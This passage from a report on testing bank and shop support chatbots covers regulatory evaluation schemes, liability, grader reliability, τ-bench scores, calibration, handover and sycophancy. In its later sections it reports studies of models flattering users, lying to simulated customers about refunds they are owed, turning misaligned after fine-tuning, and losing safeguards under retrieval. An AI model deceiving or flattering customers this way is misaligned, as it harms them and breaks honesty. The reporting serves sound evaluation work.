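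Most of the other rules described so far put the duty on whoever offers the finished chatbot. Government testers have concentrated on the underlying models, mostly looking for dangers that have little to do with customer service.

### What governments look for in a model

The latest American scheme, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), concerns hacking. In June 2026 it told security agencies to develop classified benchmarks of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out a licensing requirement. It mentions community banks only as infrastructure that may need better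 defences.

The administration finished the detailed framework by its August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had not published the framework by 13 October, when Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* listed the choice of models among the things outsiders did not know. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or the review is too short. The same briefing mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so "voluntary" may understate the government's influence.

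Britain's AI Security Institute tests for more kinds of danger, also with developers' voluntary cooperation. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and "human influence". Human influence comes closest to a trust-related property, since a business could use a persuasive model against its own customers. The institute has tested more than 30 models since November 2023, but according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had shared the results mainly with government and AI companies before that report.

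In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including through adversarial tests, and reduce the risks they find. The law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. A chatbot that persuades a few thousand customers to take a more expensive account would probably fall well short of that description.

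California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets developers of the largest models design their own risk practices but requires them to disclose the evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) gives the approach that name because government bodies can check the companies' claims, and reports that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The California law concerns catastrophic risks, meaning that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident such as a cyberattack. An unexpected $20 fee would cause that much damage only if it reached more than 50 million customers, and even then it would not be the kind of incident the law covers.

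| Scheme | Is testing compulsory? | Main risks | Closest trust-related property |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order | No | Hacking | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Hacking, biology and chemistry, autonomy, weak safeguards, human influence | Human influence |
| EU duties and code | Yes, for models with systemic risk; signing the code is optional | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | Manipulation on a large scale |
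| California, followed by New York and Illinois | In California, large developers must publish and follow their own framework | Catastrophic harm | None |

These schemes are meant to prevent disasters, so they reasonably don't check whether a model gets card fees right. A model can therefore pass all of them and still invent a refund deadline. The schemes also concentrate on the most powerful models, and a bank may well choose a smaller, cheaper one for its help desk.

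### How much changes on the way to the customer

In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok spent about 16 hours echoing extremist posts by users of the social network X. The company traced the fault to an update in the code around the chatbot and said the update was independent of the underlying language model. Testing the model alone would have given the same result before and after the update.

Experiments have found that each of the main things businesses add to a model can greatly change its behavior. One is retrieval, which should make a chatbot more accurate but can also make it less likely to admit when it doesn't know the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren et al., 2025) compared models' answers with and without retrieved documents. Google's Gemma model answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when it had no documents, and 66.1% when it had documents that did not contain enough information, because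 it tended to answer rather than decline. A bank's chatbot would run the same risk if its search found a page about using cards abroad that did not mention the fee.

Retrieval can also weaken a model's safeguards. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested 11 models on more than 5,000 harmful questions. Most gave unsafe answers more often when they worked from retrieved documents. For Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. This could happen even when the documents were harmless.

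The system prompt also affects how a chatbot behaves. Giskard, a French testing company, reported in 2025 that telling models to keep their answers short reduced their resistance to hallucination by up to 20%, apparently because correcting a false assumption takes space. Many firms would readily give that instruction because chat windows are small. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments with almost 77,000 British adults, which found that different prompts could make a model up to 27% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

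Some firms go further and fine-tune the model, which means training it on extra examples, such as conversations in the firm's preferred tone. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals and were more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when users said they were sad. Yet they did about as well as the originals on standard benchmarks. A bank that relied on the developer's benchmark scores would therefore not have known that this kind of fine-tuning had made its chatbot less reliable.

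In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. A bank is unlikely to train a support chatbot on such code, so this extreme case shows how much fine-tuning can change a model's behavior rather than what usually happens.

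Most of these experiments used models that are now old, and newer ones may change less. The changes can also be improvements. A model without documents has no source for a bank's current fees, while the finished chatbot can look them up, and a filter may catch abuse that the model would have let through. A chatbot may therefore score higher or lower in tests than the model it is built on.

Even an excellent model is not enough if the chatbot's search misses the right document. Suppose the search finds the current document for 90% of questions, and the model reads that document accurately 98% of the time. If the chatbot is wrong whenever the search fails, it will answer about 88% of questions correctly (0.90 × 0.98). A perfect model would raise that to only 90%, so the bank would gain more from fixing its search, which the model's developer may never have seen.

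### What the developer's documents tell a bank

Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* distinguishes foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, and treats documentation as a main link between them. Under Article 53 of the Act, the developer must give businesses that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, input and output formats, technical requirements and types of training data, but not test results. For models with systemic risk, the developer must put the results in a separate file that the authorities can request.

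This information goes to whoever builds the chatbot, so a bank that rents a finished product may have to ask the vendor for the information. Fine-tuning creates another gap. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a business that modifies a model generally becomes a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A bank that fine-tuned a model on old support conversations would use a tiny fraction of that, so it could change the model's behaviour considerably without taking on the developer's duties. The developer would not have to test the altered version.

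Developers often publish more than the law requires. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's tests, covered sycophancy and reported that the standard version's share of factual claims containing errors was 26% lower than GPT-4o's. Such figures can help a bank choose between two models, and a description of known weaknesses can suggest what to test. But they cannot show how often a chatbot will be wrong when it answers customers' questions about the bank's fees from the bank's documents. The American government's test results are even less useful to a bank because the benchmarks are classified.

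A bank can fill part of this gap by testing the model through the connection it normally uses, as American federal agencies may do with models they cannot inspect. It can send the same 200 questions to the bare model and to the finished chatbot, with the right documents attached each time. If only the finished chatbot fails, the fault is probably in something the bank or its vendor added. If both fail, the bank may have to switch models or change the instructions, because it can retrain a closed model only through the fine-tuning its developer allows.

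### Passing the responsibility down the chain

Contracts often decide who has to test. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains that a model developer may exclude liability for a customer's particular deployment and make the deployer responsible for testing. English negligence law may reinforce this. In the taskforce's view, as SCL summarises it, developers of general-purpose models are generally less exposed to liability when harm results from a use that someone further down the supply chain tested inadequately. Vendors that turn the model into a product may be unable either to disclaim all liability to their customers or to pass it back to the developer, according to TLT (2026), a British law firm.

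The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in September 2026 that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, who often have less power and fewer resources and are not best placed to identify risks. The committee wants responsibility to rest with those best able to prevent the harm. Every company in the chain would have duties to check high-risk systems, depending on its role and the seriousness of the risk (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). The government missed the deadline to reply and has made no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

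The committee is right about faults inside the model. A bank cannot find out why a model guesses when it should decline to answer, and a developer that fixes the problem fixes it for every business that uses the model. But the committee's principle implies that the bank should be responsible for the price list, which it can check in minutes. If a law moved all responsibility to developers, nobody would have a reason to check the list.

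### Independence and knowledge of the service

The main reason to involve a third party is that the developer and the bank both gain from an early launch. In its November 2026 report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's rules for the most capable models, including the lack of independent verification of developers' safety claims and of any requirement for safety evidence before release. The committee praised the AI Security Institute but noted that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, or that anyone will act if its assessment differs from the company's.

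Britain's rules for support chatbots have the same two gaps. No general rule requires an outsider to check a shop's chatbot, or the shop to show evidence before launch. The committee's remedies would not fill these gaps, because verifying a claim about a model's hacking ability does not test whether a shop's chatbot handles refunds correctly.

Some of the best evidence for independent testing comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely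 that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most, but it suggests that hiring an outside firm is not enough if the company being tested chooses and pays it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) applies a similar idea to the American order. It objects that the National Security Agency both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on the developers' money, assess the models and that government agencies make the final decision. This would take more time and money, though the centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff.

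Giving independent testers access to a closed frontier model is a risk. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, held workshops on how to reduce it, but left out models with niche uses. A support chatbot is easier to give testers access to, because they can talk to it as a customer would. But they also need to know the right answers, and expert help was sometimes difficult to get in Singapore's pilot.

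The bank can supply the knowledge needed for a test without controlling the result. Its staff could write the approved answers and explain the policies. An outside tester could then check those answers against the current terms, add questions the bank had not seen and grade the chatbot's replies. The tester would also need to read the system prompt, since a bank that has told its chatbot to favour a more expensive account has little reason to disclose this. A small shop that could not afford such a test could rely on an independent test of the vendor's product and check only what the chatbot says about the shop's own prices and policies.

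### How to settle the division of labour

In September 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists possible questions, including whether companies should decide for themselves if their models need independent tests. An experiment would be more useful than the companies' opinions.

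Researchers could build a support chatbot and plant known faults in copies of it, such as an old price list, a missing filter, an instruction that makes answers too short or a prompt that favours one account. The developer's testers, the bank's staff and an outside firm would each get the same number of hours to find them. If one group found 90% of the faults and another 70%, about 62 faults for each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The researchers should break down the results by type of fault, because an average could hide that each group finds different ones.

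A second study could compare models' scores with those of the chatbots built on them. If a model's hallucination rate reliably predicted its chatbots' rates across many businesses, regulators could let a bank rely on the developer's test and sample only a few of its own chatbot's answers. If the ranking of models changed from one business to the next, each business would need its own test. Singapore's pilot could have started this comparison if its organisers had collected the test results.

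The developer's testers would probably be best at finding faults that appear in every chatbot, such as a habit of guessing. They would be unlikely to find the outdated price list, because they would not know that the bank began charging for card payments abroad in the spring. The bank's staff could easily find the outdated list, but they might not report a prompt that favours the more expensive account, especially if they had written the prompt themselves.

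## Whether tests can show that a chatbot's answers are reliable

Researchers have workable methods for measuring whether a chatbot's answers are accurate and consistent, but the software that marks the answers makes more mistakes than a bank might expect. Fewer tests check whether a chatbot admits uncertainty, and tests of how it hands customers over to a person leave out much of what matters to them.

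### Accuracy about the firm's own terms

NIST's framework and Singapore's starter kit ask for accurate answers, and Article 15 of the EU's AI Act asks the same of high-risk systems. When a chatbot answers from a firm's documents, testers can split each reply into short claims and compare each claim with the documents.

*The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025), a paper on language models for financial work, includes instructions for a grader, meaning a language model that marks another model's replies. The grader labels each claim as supported, contradicted, unsupported (no document mentions it) or ambiguous. Contradicted and unsupported claims count as hallucinations. The published score is:

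faithfulness = (supported claims + ambiguous claims) ÷ all claims

Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot how to dispute a payment, and the reply makes five claims. The bank's documents support three of them, a fourth is ambiguous, and the fifth, a promise of a refund within five days, appears nowhere in the documents. The faithfulness score is 80% because the ambiguous claim counts as supported, although the documents clearly support only 60%. The invented promise is the claim most likely to cost the customer money, so the bank should read the failed claims as well as the score.

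The grader can make mistakes when it restates a reply as separate claims, before it checks any of them. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026) warns that inaccurate or incomplete claims lead to misleading results. If a reply says that payments abroad are free for premium customers, and the grader shortens this to "payments abroad are free", it will mark a correct reply as wrong.

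Some tools give only one verdict for a whole answer, and others highlight doubtful parts of it without showing the evidence. The method in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) links each claim to the relevant passage in the documents. This suits a bank better because staff can check a verdict by reading a few lines, though they must still confirm that the passage is up to date.

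### How often automated graders are wrong

Some results from automated graders are encouraging, but agreement with human experts can overstate how well a grader detects errors when errors are rare. For *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026), two experts reviewed 60 replies from a business support system, and the LLM grader agreed with the human verdict on hallucination 88% of the time. If one reply in ten contains a hallucination, a grader that never flags anything will agree with the experts 90% of the time.

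The share of errors that a grader catches is more informative, and it can be very low. In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), GPT models caught 9.3% of the hallucinations in a mental health chatbot's replies, and the same approach caught 1.6% in a second set of replies. A bank's grader should do better because card fees are less subjective than therapy, but the bank can't assume that a grader that worked well elsewhere will work on its own chatbot.

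An AI grader may be more reliable when it rejects a claim than when it accepts one. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) used GPT-5.4, with help from chess software, to check written commentary on chess games. Experts agreed with the grader in 83–94% of cases when it called a claim wrong, but in only 14–57% when it accepted a claim.

Test results also depend on how the test errors were chosen. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) compared errors planted by researchers with errors models made naturally. Detectors trained for the task had an F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were correct, of 99.6% on the planted errors but only 66–69% on the natural ones. A vendor that quotes 99% should therefore say where its test errors came from.

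These mistakes can decide whether a chatbot passes. Take the earlier example in which the bank's chatbot got 188 of 200 questions right, or 94%, and the pass mark was 97%. If the grader misses half of the 12 wrong answers and raises no false alarms, it will report 194 correct answers, which is exactly 97%. The bank can correct for this if it knows how the grader performs:

true error rate = (share of answers flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (share of errors caught − false alarm rate)

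The false alarm rate is the share of correct answers that the grader flags, which here is 3% ÷ 50%, or 6%. To find out what share of errors the grader catches, staff have to mark some answers themselves, including ones the grader accepted. If they rechecked a random sample of 50 of the 194 accepted answers, they would have an 84% chance of finding at least one of the six missed errors.

### Consistency and the τ-bench tests

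Under the AI Act, tests of a high-risk system should ensure that it performs consistently, and NIST treats reliability as part of the foundation of trustworthiness. The bank can test a chatbot that only answers questions by asking the same thing in several ways. Masserini plans to study "metamorphic" tests, in which the tester changes a question and checks whether the answer changes as it should. Rewording a question should not change the fee, but doubling the payment should double a 2% fee. The tester doesn't need an approved answer for every question. However, a chatbot that always wrongly says card payments abroad are free would pass the rewording test.

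Chatbots that can change a customer's account need a different kind of test. The best-known tests of this kind are the τ-bench family from Sierra, a company that builds AI customer service systems. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop and an airline, each with a database and a written policy. In one of the shop tasks, a language model plays a customer who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants the one that saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts.

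After the conversation, a program compares the shop's database with the only correct outcome, in which the chatbot has returned the bottle and changed nothing else. It also checks that the replies included both amounts. This method is quick and leaves little room for opinion, but a chatbot could breach policy by returning the bottle without asking the customer to confirm, and still pass.

Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that a chatbot succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass^k = pᵏ. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time would then succeed in all of four attempts about 81% of the time, and in all of eight about 66% of the time.

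In practice, testers run each task n times, count the c successes and calculate:

pass^k = (number of ways to choose k of the c successes) ÷ (number of ways to choose k of the n attempts)

If a chatbot succeeds in six of eight attempts at a task, 15 of the 70 possible sets of four attempts contain only successes, so pass^4 is 21%. The final score is the average over all tasks.

In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks on a single attempt. Over eight attempts at each shop task, it succeeded every time on about 25% of them. If every task had been equally hard, that figure would have been about 2% (0.61⁸). GPT-4o must therefore have almost always completed some tasks and rarely completed others. A bank that finds the same pattern could let its chatbot handle the tasks it completes reliably and send the rest to staff.

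Leading models now routinely score above 80% on these older tests. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) made the test harder by adding technical support for phone customers, who have to carry out some steps themselves. Models did significantly worse when they had to guide a customer than when they could do everything alone.

The banking test from Shi and colleagues is harder still. Its 97 tasks need an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 actions each. In one, the customer asks to dispute a payment and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects a higher limit while a dispute is pending, so the increase has to come first, but many models handled the requests in the order the customer made them. In another, the customer falsely claims that the bank has approved several disputes, and many models paid out the credits without checking.

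In March 2026 the best model completed 25.5% of these tasks on a single attempt, and no model completed more than 13.4% on all four attempts. Even when the researchers supplied exactly the right documents, the best score was 39.7%, so poor search was only part of the problem. Shi and colleagues later reported 37.4% for GPT-5.5, and 20.6% on all four attempts. By December 2026 Qwen3.8 Max had the highest score, 51.3%, in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent run of the test. These tasks are much more complicated than a question about a fee, so the scores don't estimate how often an ordinary support chatbot is right. They are a good reason to test a chatbot thoroughly before letting it open disputes or move money.

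The tests have had faults. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement says the company corrected wrong expected answers and ambiguities in the older tasks, and that outside auditors had found many of these faults. Princeton removed one set of results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard in December 2025 because the system's worked examples included test questions. A bank that used its test questions to improve its chatbot's instructions would make the same mistake unless it kept some back for testing.

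Reviewers read 194 conversations from the banking test and found only four in which the simulated customer's behaviour could have made a correct chatbot fail. But a simulated customer can follow its instructions and still behave unlike a real one, as Seshadri and colleagues found with shoppers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) also found differences between human and simulated users on τ-bench.

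A chatbot that passes tests in text may fail on the phone. According to Sierra, text systems that reason before replying complete about 85% of tasks in its older tests. Voice systems completed 31–51% with clear audio and 26–38% with realistic noise, accents and interruptions. They most often had trouble at the identity check, where one misheard letter in a name or email address could ruin the rest of the call.

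### Admitting uncertainty

A tester can check whether a chatbot's confidence matches its accuracy and whether it declines to answer when it should. NIST's framework calls for systems that fail safely when a question goes beyond their knowledge limits, and Singapore's kit tests whether a chatbot declines questions outside its subject.

A chatbot is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. To measure this, testers group answers by confidence and calculate:

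calibration error = the sum, over all groups, of (the group's share of all answers × the gap between its average confidence and its share of correct answers)

Suppose a chatbot gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 48 right, or 80%. It gives another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 26 right, or 65%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 5 percentage points, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, where zero would mean perfect calibration.

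Recent work suggests that a separate model can estimate the risk of error reasonably well. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.066 to 0.116 for a model that judged whether source documents supported a claim. The model still made individual mistakes. A bank could use such a model to add a warning to doubtful replies, provided the bank first checked the estimates on its own questions.

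A low calibration error may not help customers. If a chatbot is right 85% of the time and attaches "85% sure" to every answer, its calibration error is zero, but customers can't tell which answers are wrong. Testers should also check that the chatbot states lower confidence for wrong answers than for right ones. Most support chatbots don't state percentages, so testers would need to find out how customers understand phrases such as "I think" or "probably".

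Testing whether a chatbot declines to answer is closer to what customers experience. *End-to-End Chatbot Evaluation with Adaptive Reasoning and Uncertainty Filtering* (2026) describes a grader that labels each answer "true", "false" or "not given", which separates wrong answers from refusals. The distinction also helps the bank fix the fault, because a refusal may mean a document is missing, while a false answer may mean the model ignored the document.

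Counting only correct answers rewards guessing. Suppose one chatbot answers all 200 of the bank's questions and gets 12 wrong, while another declines 20, answers 180 and gets 2 wrong. The first scores 94% and the second 89%, even though the second would mislead far fewer customers. The bank could instead give one point for a right answer, none for declining and minus three for a wrong answer. The first chatbot would then score 152 and the second 172. Under this rule, answering a question raises a chatbot's expected score only if its chance of being right is above 75%.

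Graders can also fail to recognise an honest refusal. *FATHOMS-RAG* (2025) reports that its automated grader did not count the phrase "the provided excerpt does not contain" as declining to answer. A bank that relied on such a grader might change the chatbot's instructions in a way that makes it guess more often.

Only two of the banking test's 97 tasks check whether a model invents information that isn't there. When the researchers removed all the documents, models passed about 2% of the tasks on average, roughly the score they would get by passing those two and failing the rest. This suggests that models usually don't invent answers when they have no documents to draw on. The harder case is a document that covers the subject but doesn't answer the question. Google's Gemma model often guessed in that situation in the retrieval experiment. The bank could test for this by removing the fee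 from a copy of its page on using cards abroad and then asking the chatbot what the fee is.

### Handing over to a person

Some customers of financial services in the EU have a right to reach a person, and Hong Kong's banking regulator expects banks to offer that option where practicable. Neither rule includes a test of whether a chatbot transfers customers to a person at the right moment.

Tuan and Sanyal describe a level of independence at which a system acts alone within set limits and passes a case on when its confidence falls below a threshold. This works only if the system's confidence is well calibrated. If a chatbot wrongly answers that card payments abroad are free, and its confidence is above the threshold, it will not refer the question to staff.

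Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant recent test, reported in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*. They extracted common procedures from about 350,000 real support conversations at client companies of Dialpad, which makes business phone software. They then ran 17 models through 500 simulated conversations. To pass, a model had to solve the problem, transfer the customer appropriately or correctly treat the request as outside its job. It also had to follow the procedure and not claim to have done something it hadn't.

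Simple rules can check whether a model used the required tools and whether the conversation ended, but not whether a transfer was appropriate. Laskar and colleagues therefore used five language models as judges. GPT-5.4, the best model tested, passed the simple rules in 90.6% of conversations, but its overall pass rate ranged from 33.8% to 58.6% depending on the judge. The judges' average agreement was 0.524 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. At that level, two judges who each passed half the conversations would agree about 76% of the time.

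The test may also leave out some of the conversations that most need a person, because the researchers kept only scenarios that GPT-5.5 had handled successfully. Its main score combines transfers with other good outcomes, so a model could score well overall and still be poor at transferring customers to a person.

A bank would learn more from measuring how many customers who need a person get one, and how many transfers are unnecessary, than from measuring overall accuracy. Suppose 50 of 1,000 customers need a person, and the chatbot transfers 40 of them along with 95 who don't. It has transferred 80% of those who needed a person, but about 70% of its transfers were unnecessary. Its decision was right for 89.5% of all customers. A chatbot that never transferred anyone would be right for 95%, even though none of the 50 customers who needed a person would reach one.

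How soon a chatbot transfers a customer to a person also matters. Shi and colleagues noticed that when simulated customers became frustrated, GPT-5.5 searched the bank's documents for the right procedure to transfer them, while weaker models stuck to their original plan. Counting the messages between a customer's first request for a person and the transfer would show whether a chatbot keeps putting it off.

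Simulated tests provide little information about what happens after the model transfers a customer. In the Dialpad test, the conversation ends at the transfer. A real customer may then wait an hour, have to explain everything again or reach someone who can't reopen the dispute. To test what happens after a transfer, the bank would have to send trial customers through the whole service and measure how long they take to reach someone who can solve the problem.

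### Which properties the benchmarks cover

Two studies have compared existing benchmarks with EU rules. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) translated the AI Act into technical requirements and tested 12 language models against them. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) counts about 27 benchmarks in that framework and notes that no model met all the requirements. These requirements are the COMPL-AI researchers' own reading of the law and have no legal force.

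COMPL-AI tests whether a model answers consistently when general knowledge questions are misspelled, put into dialect or paraphrased. It also measures calibration error on trivia and multiple-choice questions, as a partial proxy for the Act's requirement that people can interpret a high-risk system's output. It has no test for human oversight because Guldimann and colleagues concluded that this principle places no technical requirement on the model. That is reasonable for a test of models, but handing a customer over to a person depends on the finished chatbot and the staff behind it.

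*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) sorted 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks by the model abilities and tendencies listed in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. More than 104,000 concerned the tendency to hallucinate, and about 36,000 concerned unreliable performance. Only 11 tested "self-reasoning", which includes whether a model understands the limits of its knowledge. The code's list has no category for transferring a customer to a human agent.

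The large numbers offer limited reassurance because about 88,600 of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions where any wrong answer can count as a hallucination. Prandi and colleagues also found that none of the six benchmarks systematically checked whether a model gives the same answer the next day or after a small change to the question. The τ-bench tests, which were not among the six, partly fill that gap.

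The table leaves out pass marks that companies choose for themselves, including the thresholds that the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to set.

| Property | Rules or guidance that name it | Existing test | Official pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | NIST's framework, Singapore's kit, EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Comparing each claim with source documents | None for ordinary answers; China's 90% mark includes gross errors in sensitive services, averaged with other risks |
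| Consistency | NIST's framework, EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Reworded questions, repeated tasks scored with pass^k | None |
| Admitted uncertainty | NIST's framework, Singapore's kit | Calibration error, questions that the documents can't answer | None |
| Handover to a person | EU rules for some financial services, Hong Kong's guidance | Simulated conversations in which a transfer can be the right ending | None |

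## Whether tests can show that a chatbot serves the customer's interests

Researchers have also built tests for whether a chatbot flatters customers, pressures them or steers them towards whatever earns the bank most. They built many of these tests in 2025 and 2026. Most are meant for general assistants, though, and hardly any rules require a bank to run them.

### Agreeing with the customer

Few rules mention sycophancy. California's SB 1119 limits excessive flattery of children, and China's rules on human-like services forbid flattery that makes users emotionally dependent. An FDA advisory committee identified sycophancy as a risk in mental health devices, according to *When the market asks no price*. None of these covers an ordinary support chatbot.

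The simplest tests check whether a model abandons a correct answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) explains that in the SycEval benchmark, the tester disputes a model's correct answers and records how often it switches to a wrong one. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* describes a quicker method, in which researchers ask each question twice, once plainly and once with a mistaken belief attached ("I think the answer is X"), and subtract the first error rate from the second. A bank could easily do the same. If its chatbot gets 12 of 200 questions wrong when customers ask neutrally, and 32 wrong when they include a mistaken belief, those beliefs have added ten percentage points to the error rate.

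Flattery often contains no factual error that a tester could check. ELEPHANT, a benchmark for this "social" sycophancy, uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. A grader checks whether the model validates someone the readers blamed, softens its criticism or accepts that person's version of events. Testers also present some quarrels from both sides. A model that tells each party they are not at fault contradicts itself, so testers can score this part without judging tone.

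These benchmarks can give opposite results. Klem and Peters (2026) point out in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* that SycEval ranked Gemini the most sycophantic of the models compared, while ELEPHANT ranked it the least. They ran ELEPHANT on four companies' models, through both the consumer apps and the APIs that developers use. The apps were generally more sycophantic, but DeepSeek told both parties to a quarrel that they were not at fault in 82.3% of cases through its API and 43% through its app. A bank should therefore test its finished chatbot. The tests should include upset customers, because Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) found in *SyPS* that emotional pressure and requests for validation often made replies about the same situation more sycophantic.

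*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of harm from sycophancy. Eleven models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one of three experiments, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one gave about 25% higher ratings of how right they were and were about 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more eager to use it again.

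A dispute over a refund is not a quarrel with a friend, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the result is a warning about satisfaction scores, because a bank that uses them to choose between two versions of its chatbot may choose the more flattering one. (OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it flattered users too much.)

### Pressure and lies on the company's behalf

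The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative techniques, its code of practice for general-purpose models covers manipulation on a large scale, and China's rules on human-like services forbid psychological manipulation. The best-known test is *DarkBench* (2025), named after "dark patterns", the design tricks that websites use to push people into choices. It has 660 prompts meant to provoke six kinds of conduct:

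- favouring the developer's own products
- posing as a friend to keep the user
- flattery
- claiming human traits
- producing harmful content
- "sneaking", or changing the meaning of a text that the user wanted rephrased

Other models graded the replies of 14 models. On average, 48% of the replies showed the conduct being tested for, ranging from 13% for flattery to 79% for sneaking. Most of the 14 models date from 2024, so the scores are outdated. The list of conduct is still useful, but the test prompts each model without the instructions a bank would give it.

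*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) comes much closer to a bank's situation. Its benchmark, KnownLieBench, covers eight kinds of customer service, including billing disputes and cancelled subscriptions. In 64 of its 112 cases, a written rule entitles the customer to something the company would rather not give. The tester first asks the model, with no customer present, what the customer is owed. The conversation counts only if the model answers correctly, which largely rules out ignorance as an explanation for a false denial. The model then talks to a simulated customer under one of three prompts: a neutral one, one that describes the company's financial interest, and one that tells it to lie.

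Under the neutral prompt, every model with a reported figure made false claims in at most 2.1% of conversations. The average across 18 models was about 24% with the financial incentive and about 69% with the instruction to lie. Results varied widely by model. GPT-5.5 never lied under either of these two prompts, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of conversations with only the incentive. Claude Sonnet 5 almost never lied for the incentive but lied in over a third of conversations when told to.

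These rates may be higher than a milder prompt would produce. In the refund cases, the "incentive" prompt contained an order to avoid paying "by any means available to you in the conversation", which is close to an instruction to deceive. Each model also had only eight such cases in each kind of service, and in repeat runs the results for a single kind of service changed by nine percentage points on average. But the simulated customer and the grader cost only about $12 per model, so a bank could afford to run many more cases based on its own rules.

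Another approach is to measure how manipulation affects people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured, among other outcomes, whether participants invested a bonus or bought a health supplement. Such experiments can detect pressure that works without false statements. They need many participants (this study had 2,762 in India alone), so a regulator or a developer is more likely to run one than a bank is.

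### Recommending whatever pays

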